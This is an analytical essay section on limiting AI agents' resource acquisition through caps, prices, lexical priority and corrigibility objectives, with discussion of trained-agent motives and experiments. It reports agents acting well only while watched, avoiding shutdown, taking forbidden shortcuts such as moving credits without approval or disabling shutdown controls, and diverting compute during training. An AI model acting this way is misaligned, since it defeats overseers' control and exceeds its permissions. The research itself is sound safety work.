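A cap on expected use permits some very large acquisitions. The agent with the coin uses 2.5 units on average but five in half of its runs. An agent that takes a million units once in a million runs uses only one unit per run on average. An agent has no reason to gamble like this when returns diminish, as in the running example, but it does when they increase. If every possible pair of components is worth 1 point, taking one component in every run earns nothing, while a one-in-a-million chance of a million components is worth about 500,000 points per run. Against such an agent,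 a cap on average use gives almost no protection from a single huge seizure of resources.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the long-run average meets the requirement in almost every run, which is a stronger result than a limit on the expected value. They tested this with four regions where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But an agent can satisfy a long-run average and still take far more than its share for a while, as long as it makes up for it later.

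To cap use in every run, rather than on average, the designer can include a running count of units in the state and remove any action that would take the count over the limit. The result is an ordinary decision problem, so the agent needs neither a multiplier nor a coin flip. However, some tasks become impossible. With a limit of four units in every run, the agent can't complete the five-unit task and earns nothing from it, whereas a cap of four on expected use would have let it attempt the task 80 per cent of the time and earn 72 points on average.

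Steep charges raise the same choice. Suppose an agent uses four units or none with equal probability, and the charge for n units is λn²/2. The charge on its average use of two units is 2λ, but the average of the charges on each run is 4λ, because each run's use is squared before averaging. The second version penalizes erratic use as well as heavy use. It also fits inside an ordinary reward, since an agent with a running count of k units can lose λ(k + ½) points for the next one. The first version doesn't fit, because it depends on a curved function of how often the agent visits each state, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that such goals cannot be written as a fixed reward for states and actions.

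## Giving cost or task absolute priority

A linear resource cost, however high, sets a rate at which the agent will trade resources for task reward. A designer who can't settle on a rate could instead rank task reward and resource savings, so that the lower-ranked aim matters only between plans that tie on the higher-ranked one. This is called lexical priority, or lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

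A cost-first agent prefers the plan with the lower expected resource use and breaks ties by choosing the one with the higher expected task reward. A task-first agent applies the same two criteria in the opposite order.

In the running example, the cost-first agent buys nothing and never succeeds. Raising the task's value from 100 points to a billion makes no difference. The agent would even turn down certain success if it came with a one-in-a-million chance of using a single unit.

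By contrast, the task-first agent has no best plan if the supply is unlimited, because a larger quantity always gives a higher chance of success. Ten units give it a 99.3 per cent chance, and twenty give it 99.995 per cent. If the supply is limited, the agent takes all of it. Ranking cost second has no effect, because two different quantities never give the same chance of success.

Suppose instead that five units guarantee success. All plans with five or more units then tie on the task, so the agent takes exactly five to minimize cost. Task-first priority therefore rules out only acquisitions that don't help with the task at all. Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep testing its 32 paperclips as long as each test helped at all, while a cost-first version would make none.

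### When some use is unavoidable

A cost-first agent acquires resources unless it has a plan that uses none. Suppose it has to run a cold store for 100 days, at one unit of energy per day. Insulation takes 30 units to make and halves the daily use, so it cuts the total from 100 units to 80. The agent would make the insulation even if the building work spoiled all the food. It would also acquire the tool that halves the energy for each job, if it can't refuse the jobs and there are more than eight.

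Rare accidents can also give the cost-first agent a reason to acquire resources. Suppose a leak has a 1 per cent chance of wasting 5,000 units, and a valve made from 20 units would prevent it. The valve reduces expected use from 50 units to 20, so the agent makes it. If fitting the valve also lowered the task reward by 40 points, an agent with a linear charge would make it only at prices above 1.33 points per unit, but the cost-first agent would still make it.

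Ranking cost first also doesn't limit the acquisition of resources that the designer's count leaves out. All plans that use only unmetered units have zero cost, so the agent chooses among them by task performance, and in the running example it takes every unmetered unit it can find.

### A price that gives the same choice

If the agent has finitely many policies, a high enough linear charge makes it choose exactly as a cost-first agent would. To show this, write V(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected resource use. Let c be the lowest use that any policy achieves, and let v be the highest task reward among the policies that use only c. The cost-first agent therefore ends up with v and c. Under a linear charge, this result beats a policy π that uses more than c exactly when

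v − λc > V(π) − λC(π)

which we can rearrange as

λ > [V(π) − v] / [C(π) − c]

The right-hand side is the task reward that π gains for each extra unit it uses. There are finitely many policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. At any positive price above that ratio, the least-cost policies beat all the others. Those policies all incur the same charge, so the agent picks the one with the highest task reward, as the cost-first agent does. Randomizing between policies doesn't help, because a mixture's total is an average of the totals for its parts. When c is zero, the largest ratio is the choke price.

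Here is an example with four plans, all of which use some energy.

| Plan | Expected use | Task reward | Reward gained per extra unit, compared with plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Uses no extra units |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 2.3 |

The cost-first agent picks plan 2, and so does an agent with a linear charge above 15. The task-first agent picks plan 4, and so does an agent with a linear charge below 1.43, which is the reward plan 4 gains over plan 3 for each extra unit it uses. Between those values, an agent with a linear charge picks plan 3, which neither the cost-first nor the task-first agent would choose. Plan 3 earns 40 points less than plan 4 and uses 28 fewer units.

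Operations researchers have studied this conversion for ranked aims in general. According to Zarepisheh and Khorram (2011), earlier work had attempted it only for linear problems and for problems with a finite set of options. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* points out that finding suitable weights can take a long time, and instead uses infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The manual for Gurobi, a program that solves optimization problems, advises against weights above a million because they can cause numerical difficulties, and it offers ranked objectives as an alternative.

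### When no price is high enough

With infinitely many policies, there may be no largest ratio. This causes no problem in the running example, even if the agent can buy fractions of a unit, because the average gain per unit never exceeds 50.

The equivalence fails when tiny amounts of a resource are extremely productive. Suppose k units earn 100√k points. The average gain is then 1,000 points per unit for 0.01 units and 10,000 for 0.0001 units, and it grows without limit as the amount shrinks. An agent charged λ points per unit acquires (50/λ)² units, which is 0.25 when λ is 100 and 0.0025 when λ is 1,000. As λ rises, the amount approaches zero but never reaches it.

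In that example a high price comes close to the cost-first result, but it doesn't when the benefit stays the same as the cost shrinks. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for sending a radio signal of any strength. However high the price, an agent with a linear charge can keep almost all of the 10 points by sending a faint enough signal, while the cost-first agent sends nothing and earns nothing.

When task rewards are unbounded, there is also no price high enough to prevent acquisition. The agent that earns 1 point for every possible pair among its components will acquire them under any linear charge if the supply is unlimited, whereas a cost-first agent takes none. Similarly, if there is no upper limit on what a task could be worth, no single price is high enough for every task.

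### The continuity axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single number, its utility. Lexical orders violate one of these axioms, known as continuity or the Archimedean axiom. As Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) sets out, if an agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r must be better than q and another must be worse, with both gambles giving p and r probabilities above zero.

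Take a task worth 100 points and three outcomes:

- p: the task succeeds and uses nothing
- q: the task fails and uses nothing
- r: the task succeeds and uses one unit

The cost-first agent prefers p to q and q to r. A gamble that gives p with probability 0.999999 and r otherwise has an expected use of one millionth of a unit, so the agent prefers q to the gamble, even though q is certain to fail. The same happens with any probability of p below 1, so the agent violates the axiom.

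An agent with a linear charge of 1,000 ranks the three outcomes in the same order, because their totals are 100, 0 and −900. But it prefers the gamble to q whenever the probability of r is below 10 per cent. With a charge of a million, the limit is 0.01 per cent. Raising the charge reduces the risk the agent accepts but never to zero, so no charge reproduces the cost-first order over all gambles. A charge can reproduce it over a finite list of policies because such a list has a smallest nonzero difference in expected use.

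In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens to expected utility without this axiom, and *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* credits him and Robert Thrall with starting the subject. Each gamble then has a list of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent compares the first entries and moves to the next only if they tie, as Blume and colleagues explain in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post, interprets the later entries as preferences for which the agent wouldn't sacrifice any probability of getting the important things.

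*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the violation as an advantage, arguing that safe agents need preferences of this kind. This is most plausible for aims on which many plans score exactly the same, such as leaving an off-switch alone. Resource use is a poor choice for top priority because almost any two real plans differ at least slightly in expected energy use, so the task would hardly ever affect which plan is chosen.

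### Slack

The usual remedy is to allow some slack, so that the agent keeps every plan that is nearly best on the first aim and picks the one that is best on the second. With cost first and a slack of four units, the agent in the running example buys four, as it would under a cap of four. Unlike a cap, slack is measured from the lowest achievable use. If that is ten units, the agent can use up to 14 with the same slack, but it could not meet a cap of four.

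Slack also gives the task-first agent a best plan. If it may fall 1 point short of the unreachable 100, it buys 9.2 units, which bring it to 99. With a slack of 10 points, it buys 4.6. A fixed slack has the same scale problem as a fixed price, because an agent with 1 point of slack on a task worth 10,000 buys 18.4 units. A slack of 1 per cent avoids this, because the agent then buys 9.2 units whatever the task is worth. But a percentage slack doesn't restrain an agent like the paperclip maximizer if it has unlimited steel, because the task's value then has no upper limit from which to measure the slack.

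Slack can make a choice depend on options that the agent doesn't take. Suppose a cost-first agent has a slack of one unit and two plans, one that uses 3 units and earns 20 points and another that uses 4 units and earns 50. It chooses the 4-unit plan. Adding a third plan that uses 2.5 units and earns nothing lowers the agent's limit to 3.5 units, so it switches to the 3-unit plan. Under a linear charge, adding a plan that the agent doesn't take never changes its choice.

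### Learning to follow a ranking

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) shows how an agent can learn by trial and error to follow a ranking of objectives. It extends a 1998 method by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári and adds proofs that the learning converges.

One family of their algorithms estimates each action's long-run value separately for each aim. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose value on the first aim is within a tolerance τ of the best, then keeps the best of those on the second aim, and so on. The other family trains a policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers to stop progress on a lower-priority aim from undoing progress on a higher one, which in effect means searching for suitable weights on the aims.

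The convergence theorem for the first family requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and either discounting or tasks that always end. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and τ must be positive but smaller than any gap between the values of two actions. Read literally, the condition on τ excludes ties. A second aim matters only when there are ties, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero gap. Skalse and colleagues call it "quite strong" because the designer generally can't know that gap in advance.

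They therefore prove a weaker result for any positive τ. In the long run, the agent's shortfall on each of its top two aims is at most τ/(1 − γ), but they guarantee no such limit for a third aim. The bound divides by 1 − γ because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With a tolerance of 0.1 units per step and γ = 0.99, a cost-first agent could exceed the lowest achievable resource use by 10 discounted units.

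In their experiments, the agents ranked a safety cost first and task reward second. None of the costs was for acquiring resources, but the results show what can happen when cost comes first:

- In a pole-balancing game with a penalty for leaving a safe region, one of the ranked agents earned about as much reward as ordinary learners and was still quite safe. The other two reduced the cost further and earned less.
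- In a grid world with unsafe squares, the safest agent failed to earn any reward.
- In a simulated road junction, all the agents, ranked or not, had about as many collisions as one that acted at random, though they still got better at reaching their destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, since the agents made progress on the second aim when the first was too hard. The result is less reassuring for someone who relies on the ranking for protection, because the agents pursued the task without having learned to avoid the cost. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during training. Its advantage over a cap is that the designer doesn't have to know beforehand how low the cost can go.

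### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranked the parts of an agent's objective to make it corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic model, an assistant can wait for a person's approval, act without approval, which disables the off-switch, or shut itself down. Its objective has five parts, in descending order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact part adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure of the world's state.

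Resource use has no rank of its own and counts only if it affects one of the auxiliary goals in the impact measure. Nayebi mentions preserving a power supply as one possible auxiliary goal, but the proofs don't require it. In the revised version, published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests two others: whether the agent could be switched off at the next step, and whether its values stay the same. With only these two, an agent could gather any amount of energy without registering an impact, as long as doing so affected neither. The main restraint on acquisition would then be the person who approves each action.

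Although Nayebi calls the objective lexicographic, the agent maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of the five parts. Let α₄ be the weight on impact and α₅ the weight on the task, whose reward lies between −B and B. If the smallest nonzero impact has size c, the condition for impact to take priority over the task is

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

The ratio 2B/c is the largest possible gain on the task divided by the smallest possible impact. It is a very cautious version of the price bound above, and it also requires a limit on task reward and a smallest nonzero difference in cost. With B = 100 and c = 0.01, impact must weigh more than 20,000 times as much as the task. Nayebi argues that a smallest impact exists because the penalty takes only finitely many values. An impact measure that varied continuously would have no smallest value, and he describes the extension to continuous actions as ongoing work.

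Given these weights, Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has zero impact and otherwise does the task as well as it can. The proof relies on comparing each policy with one that has zero impact, and such a policy may not exist if the power supply is an auxiliary goal and the task has to draw on it. The proof that people benefit also assumes that they refuse any action they expect to be worse than a shutdown. An assistant that waits for approval can still do harm if people approve everything.

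Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility across a class of environments where the agent can, among other things, replace its reward with a higher constant. His own objective is also a single number, but the games in his positive theorems don't include this action. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies any given goal. It claims to meet four of the same five requirements, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns any new agents that the first one creates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Nayebi's framework doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. In the original off-switch game, that uncertainty makes the agent accept being switched off.

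The guarantee is much weaker when the agent acts over many rounds, because small gains in later rounds can add up to more than the loss from one violation. Nayebi's theorem for this case assumes that three safety margins are each larger than

2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where M is the largest total that the weighted parts can reach in one round. He acknowledges that when γ is 0.5 or more, raising the top weight can't achieve this, and he suggests clipping the rewards instead.

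The other conditions make the limit on γ stricter. The margin for impact is always smaller than α₄, and the required order and gaps of the weights make M larger than 4.5 × α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 0.1. The theorem's bound on the probability of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds at γ = 0.09, it multiplies any errors in the learned reward or in planning by about 2.8 billion. Unless clipping removes the limit on γ, the guarantee covers only agents that give almost no weight to later steps. At γ = 0.09, a processor that earns 1 point per step forever is worth less than 0.1 points at the moment of purchase, so these agents have little reason to acquire lasting resources.

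## From optimal agents to trained ones

The thresholds so far, from the choke price to Nayebi's weights, apply to agents that maximize the reward their designer wrote. To build most current AI agents, developers instead let a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) act, and use the reward to adjust the numbers. The trained network need not contain a copy of the reward or weigh gains against charges before it acts.

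A resource penalty in the training reward changes which behaviour training reinforces, but it may not give the agent a matching dislike of resources.

### How a charge enters training

In policy-gradient training, a common method, the agent tries different actions, and those that earn more reward than usual become more likely. When the delivery robot faces a deduction of 2 points for charging its battery, driving immediately earns 0.11 points more on average, so the optimal robot always drives without charging. A robot in training has to discover this from single deliveries, and the luck of whether each one succeeds changes the reward by far more than 0.11 points. By a rough calculation, the robot needs more than 8,000 deliveries under each plan before the gap between the average rewards is twice its standard error. With a deduction of 5, it needs about eleven under each plan. A deduction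 just above the choke price therefore stops an optimal agent from acquiring the resource at once, but may take a very long time to change the behavior of an agent that learns.

A very high price has a different problem. Once the robot stops charging its battery, it no longer incurs the deduction, so further training provides no information about the deduction. An agent whose training tasks never gave it a reason to try buying extra resources would receive the same rewards at a price of 10 as at zero.

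Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy avoid these problems by assuming unlimited trial and error, as Skalse and colleagues do. A robot can't meet that assumption, because trying every action even once would soon wreck it.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorems that count reward functions, also made the best-known argument against treating trained agents as reward maximizers. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognize rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button delivers the reward, it has no particular motive to press the button itself, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek reward.

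An obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

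The essay is about policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. Turner said he had not yet tried to analyse agents that start as language models. That is a large gap today, because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, prices and budgets before a resource cost is added to its reward.

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, at least in a system that understands the world well, so he expected training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, suggested that if reward and task completion go together in the early examples, an agent might come to value the task itself, and once it understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change that value.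 Christiano thought this would require reward and task completion to match perfectly, which is a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden also found Byrnes's story less plausible if the two always differ a little.

A resource charge makes an agent that ignores it score differently from one that accounts for it on every task that uses resources. At a price of 10, an agent in the running example that ignores the charge and buys ten units scores −0.7 points, while one that buys 3.2 units scores 47.8. Training would strongly select against the first agent. This supports Christiano's view of how the agent will behave in training, but it doesn't establish the agent's motive, since an agent that dislikes using resources could do just as well as one that wants reward.

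The motive matters because the two kinds of agent fail differently. If Christiano is right, the thresholds and loopholes from earlier sections apply fairly well to a capable trained agent, which will switch to an unmetered supply, and may tamper with the meter, whenever that increases its reward. If Turner is right, the agent may dislike resources in a way that no longer depends on the charge, and this dislike could be broader or narrower than the designer intended.

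### Two lessons from one training record

Suppose a developer trains an agent on many tasks like the running example, each worth 100 points. Electricity is the only resource, and its price is 10 per unit. By the end of training the agent buys about 3.2 units every time. It could have learned either of two things:

- resources are costly everywhere
- use few units of the kind counted here

Both lead to the same purchases and the same reward on every training task, so the reward favours neither. Which one the network learns depends on its initialisation and on which is easier to learn.

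To tell them apart, a researcher could offer the trained agent ten battery packs that are just as useful as the electricity but have never carried a cost in the reward. An agent that treats all resources as costly takes about three, while an agent that has learned only to save electricity takes all ten. The researcher has to make sure the agent knows the packs will work, because otherwise it might leave some behind for that reason alone.

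An agent that maximized the written reward would also take all ten packs. A designer who wants restraint in general therefore hopes the agent will learn something broader than the reward it was trained on.

The agent may also have learned only a habit of buying three units, and nothing about costs. Raising the task's value to 10,000 points would reveal this, because an agent that weighs costs against benefits would then buy 12.4 units of electricity, while an agent with the habit would still buy about three. Training at many prices and with many kinds of resource would rule out the narrowest habits, but some kinds of resource would always remain untested.

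An agent might also economize only while it expects a penalty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that policies with misaligned goals would behave as people want while they expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior, and would seek power more directly once they detected that training was over. The battery packs might not expose such an agent, because it could recognize a laboratory test and take three. The researcher would have to compare its choices when it believes someone is counting with its choices when it believes nobody is.

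### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

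Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the rewards. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem is about an agent that reaches a state it never visited in training and can either shut down or carry on. It applies the retargetability result of Turner and Tadepalli, who had stressed that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, to the goals that fit the training record. The proof has three steps:

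1. Take a compatible goal that makes shutting down optimal. The shutdown state gives its reward only once.
2. Swap that reward with the reward of a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent is patient enough, carrying on is now better, because it collects the larger reward again and again.
3. Check that the new goal still fits the training record. It does, because the swap changed only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training.

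If there are n such recurring states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With ten states, that is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The second step requires that no reward is negative, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their assumptions. A learned charge could violate this assumption. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutting down gives −5 once, and the agent can otherwise stay in a state that gives −1 at every step. Staying adds up to −10, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives −1 and staying adds up to −50, so the agent still shuts down. The theorem would therefore not apply to a goal that gave every state outside shutdown a negative reward.

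But the training record doesn't force the agent to learn such a goal. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training, so the record places no limits on the rewards of the states it can now reach. A goal that deducts 10 points per unit in familiar states and adds 10 points per unit in unfamiliar ones fits the record perfectly. Letting the charge move between states was a mistake in the count of reward functions for Pac-Man, because the designer had fixed it in place. Nobody has fixed the charge for an agent in unfamiliar states, so it can vary there.

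This conclusion depends heavily on another of their assumptions, that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Real networks carry over features they have learned, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end, rather than assigning a separate reward to each unfamiliar state. A goal that reverses the value of resources in unfamiliar places seems a strange thing to learn. Clark points out that the theorem replaces the assumption of an optimal agent with that of a training-compatible one, so some idealization remains. For a resource charge, the result is a reason to test agents in new settings, but n/(n + 1) is not an estimate of how often they will fail.

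### When the reward gives a means a value of its own

So far in this section, the designer has wanted exactly what the reward measures. But a designer usually penalizes an agent for resources because of what it might do with them, so the penalty applies to a means rather than an end. Past experience with rewards that value a means is discouraging, although most of it comes from rewarding the means rather than penalizing it.

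In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a world with three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state and −1 in the second state, which is a stepping stone to the third. In the third, the real goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state. At each step it can try to move on or stay where it is, but an attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. The agent maximizes average reward.

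With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to always try to move on. This takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under the mistaken reward, an agent that stays there forever collects 5 points per step, while one that keeps moving collects only 1.03. The agent therefore stays and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst average possible in this world.

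The mistake can be much smaller. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that mix the true reward of each state with its value, the future reward that can be expected from that state. Their first theorem shows that for any minimum share of value in the mixture, however small, every policy that is best for the mixture earns the worst possible average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a share of just over 2 per cent is enough.

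Such mixtures can arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices, because people tend to choose what they expect to turn out well. Marklund and colleagues consider a learning method that assumes people judge each step only by the reward already received. They prove that if people judge each step by its prospects, the method learns the value instead of the reward, given unlimited data of a suitable kind. They also describe an agent that other researchers trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

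The theorem doesn't apply to a resource charge. It covers rewards that move towards the value of each state, and in this world a charge on the stepping stone moves the reward away from that value. Marklund and colleagues also limit the theorem to this example, though they expect the problem wherever good outcomes are hard to repeat and promising but unrewarding states are easy to revisit.

We can still use the same world to show the effect of a holding charge. The stepping stone now represents holding some equipment, and we deduct the charge from the reward at every step the agent spends there.

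| Reward for the stepping stone | Charge per step there | What the agent does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0 | Keeps moving | 0.97 |
| −1 (correct) | 10 | Keeps moving | 0.97 |
| −1 (correct) | 200 | Stays in the common state | 0 |
| 5 (mistaken) | 0 | Stays on the stepping stone | −1 |
| 5 (mistaken) | 10 | Keeps moving | 0.97 |

In the last row the charge corrects the mistake, and any charge between about 4 and 105 would do the same, so the designer doesn't need to set it precisely. A linear charge is therefore a sensible correction if people have taught an agent to value equipment for its own sake.

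Too high a charge makes the agent idle. Under average reward, deducting 200 points for every step with the equipment ranks policies exactly as adding 200 points for every step without it does. Going without equipment is then rewarded in itself, and the agent can collect that reward forever by doing nothing. This idleness loses 0.97 points per step in this world, about half the loss from the mistaken bonus. The loss could be far larger where idleness is harmful, such as for an agent that runs a hospital's backup generators.

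### Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments could show what trained agents learn from a resource cost, but they have to distinguish using less from acquiring less, because measuring only use would not detect hoarding.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cost to acquisition. In its main test, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop and can have up to seven tools for looking up information. A set of tools earns 1 point if it includes everything the request requires, and loses λ times the tools' total cost. In one trial, the researchers told the language model qwen-plus the costs and a λ of 0.12, and let it choose the tools for 67 requests.

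| Costs of the tools | Requests for which qwen-plus chose enough tools | Average payoff of qwen-plus | Average payoff of a trained stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 39% | 0.024 | 0.400 |
| Varied | 31% | −0.121 | 0.331 |

With equal costs, all seven tools together cost 0.84 points, so a model that always took all of them would have averaged 0.16. The figures imply that qwen-plus took about three tools per request, while the requests needed 3.7 on average. It acquired too little, whereas the convergence thesis gives reason to fear that a model would acquire too much. But the trial used one prompt and one cost level, with no comparison at zero cost, so the shortfall may have come from the model misjudging which tools it needed rather than from the cost.

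The researchers did vary the cost coefficient λ, between 0.05 and 0.20, for the stopping rule in the last column. This rule is a separate program that takes a ranked list of tools and determines how far down the list to go. They gave it λ as an input and trained it to maximize the payoff after costs. It is a good way to limit an agent's tools, but its choices aren't evidence about what the agent itself would acquire.

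In a live test, the same rule gave the agent 4.4 of the seven tools on average. The agent made 7.0 tool calls per request, compared with 6.8 when it had all seven tools. It completed 45 of the 67 requests, compared with 39, though that difference could easily be chance. Access fell by 37 per cent but use didn't fall, so measuring only use would have missed the change.

Other experiments have a price or an opportunity to acquire resources improperly, but not both. In Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, language-model agents compete for shares of a fixed resource, and their bids, rather than the experimenters, determine the price per unit. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark scored agents for seeking power in text-based adventure games rather than charging them for each unit of a resource.

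*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would take useful shortcuts, which their instructions usually forbade. In one of the seven tasks, an agent short of cloud-computing credits could move some from another team without the required approval. In others, the shortcut was to use someone else's account or disable shutdown controls. Across ten models, agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

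The experimenters varied how useful the shortcut was rather than the charge for taking it. The agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open, and in 37 when that route was blocked. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Both results fit the idea that agents acquire things because they help. However, telling the agents that success was critical didn't change the rate, whereas an optimal agent under a linear charge acquires more as the task's value rises. A sentence in a prompt may not change how much a model values a task, so this isn't strong evidence against the optimal-agent account. It does suggest that a charge mentioned in a prompt might have less effect than the same charge in a calculation.

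Agents can also acquire resources during training without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called ROME, reports that the agent diverted some of their computing capacity to a purpose unrelated to its tasks.

None of these experiments varies the cost of resources and measures how much the agent itself then acquires. An experiment that did both would give the same agent the same tasks at zero cost and at several higher costs, and would separately record how many units it took, used and kept afterwards. If a higher cost reduced use but not the number of units taken, the agent would have learned to economize without acquiring less. If both fell, the researchers could offer it an equally useful resource that had never carried a cost, and see whether it showed the same restraint.
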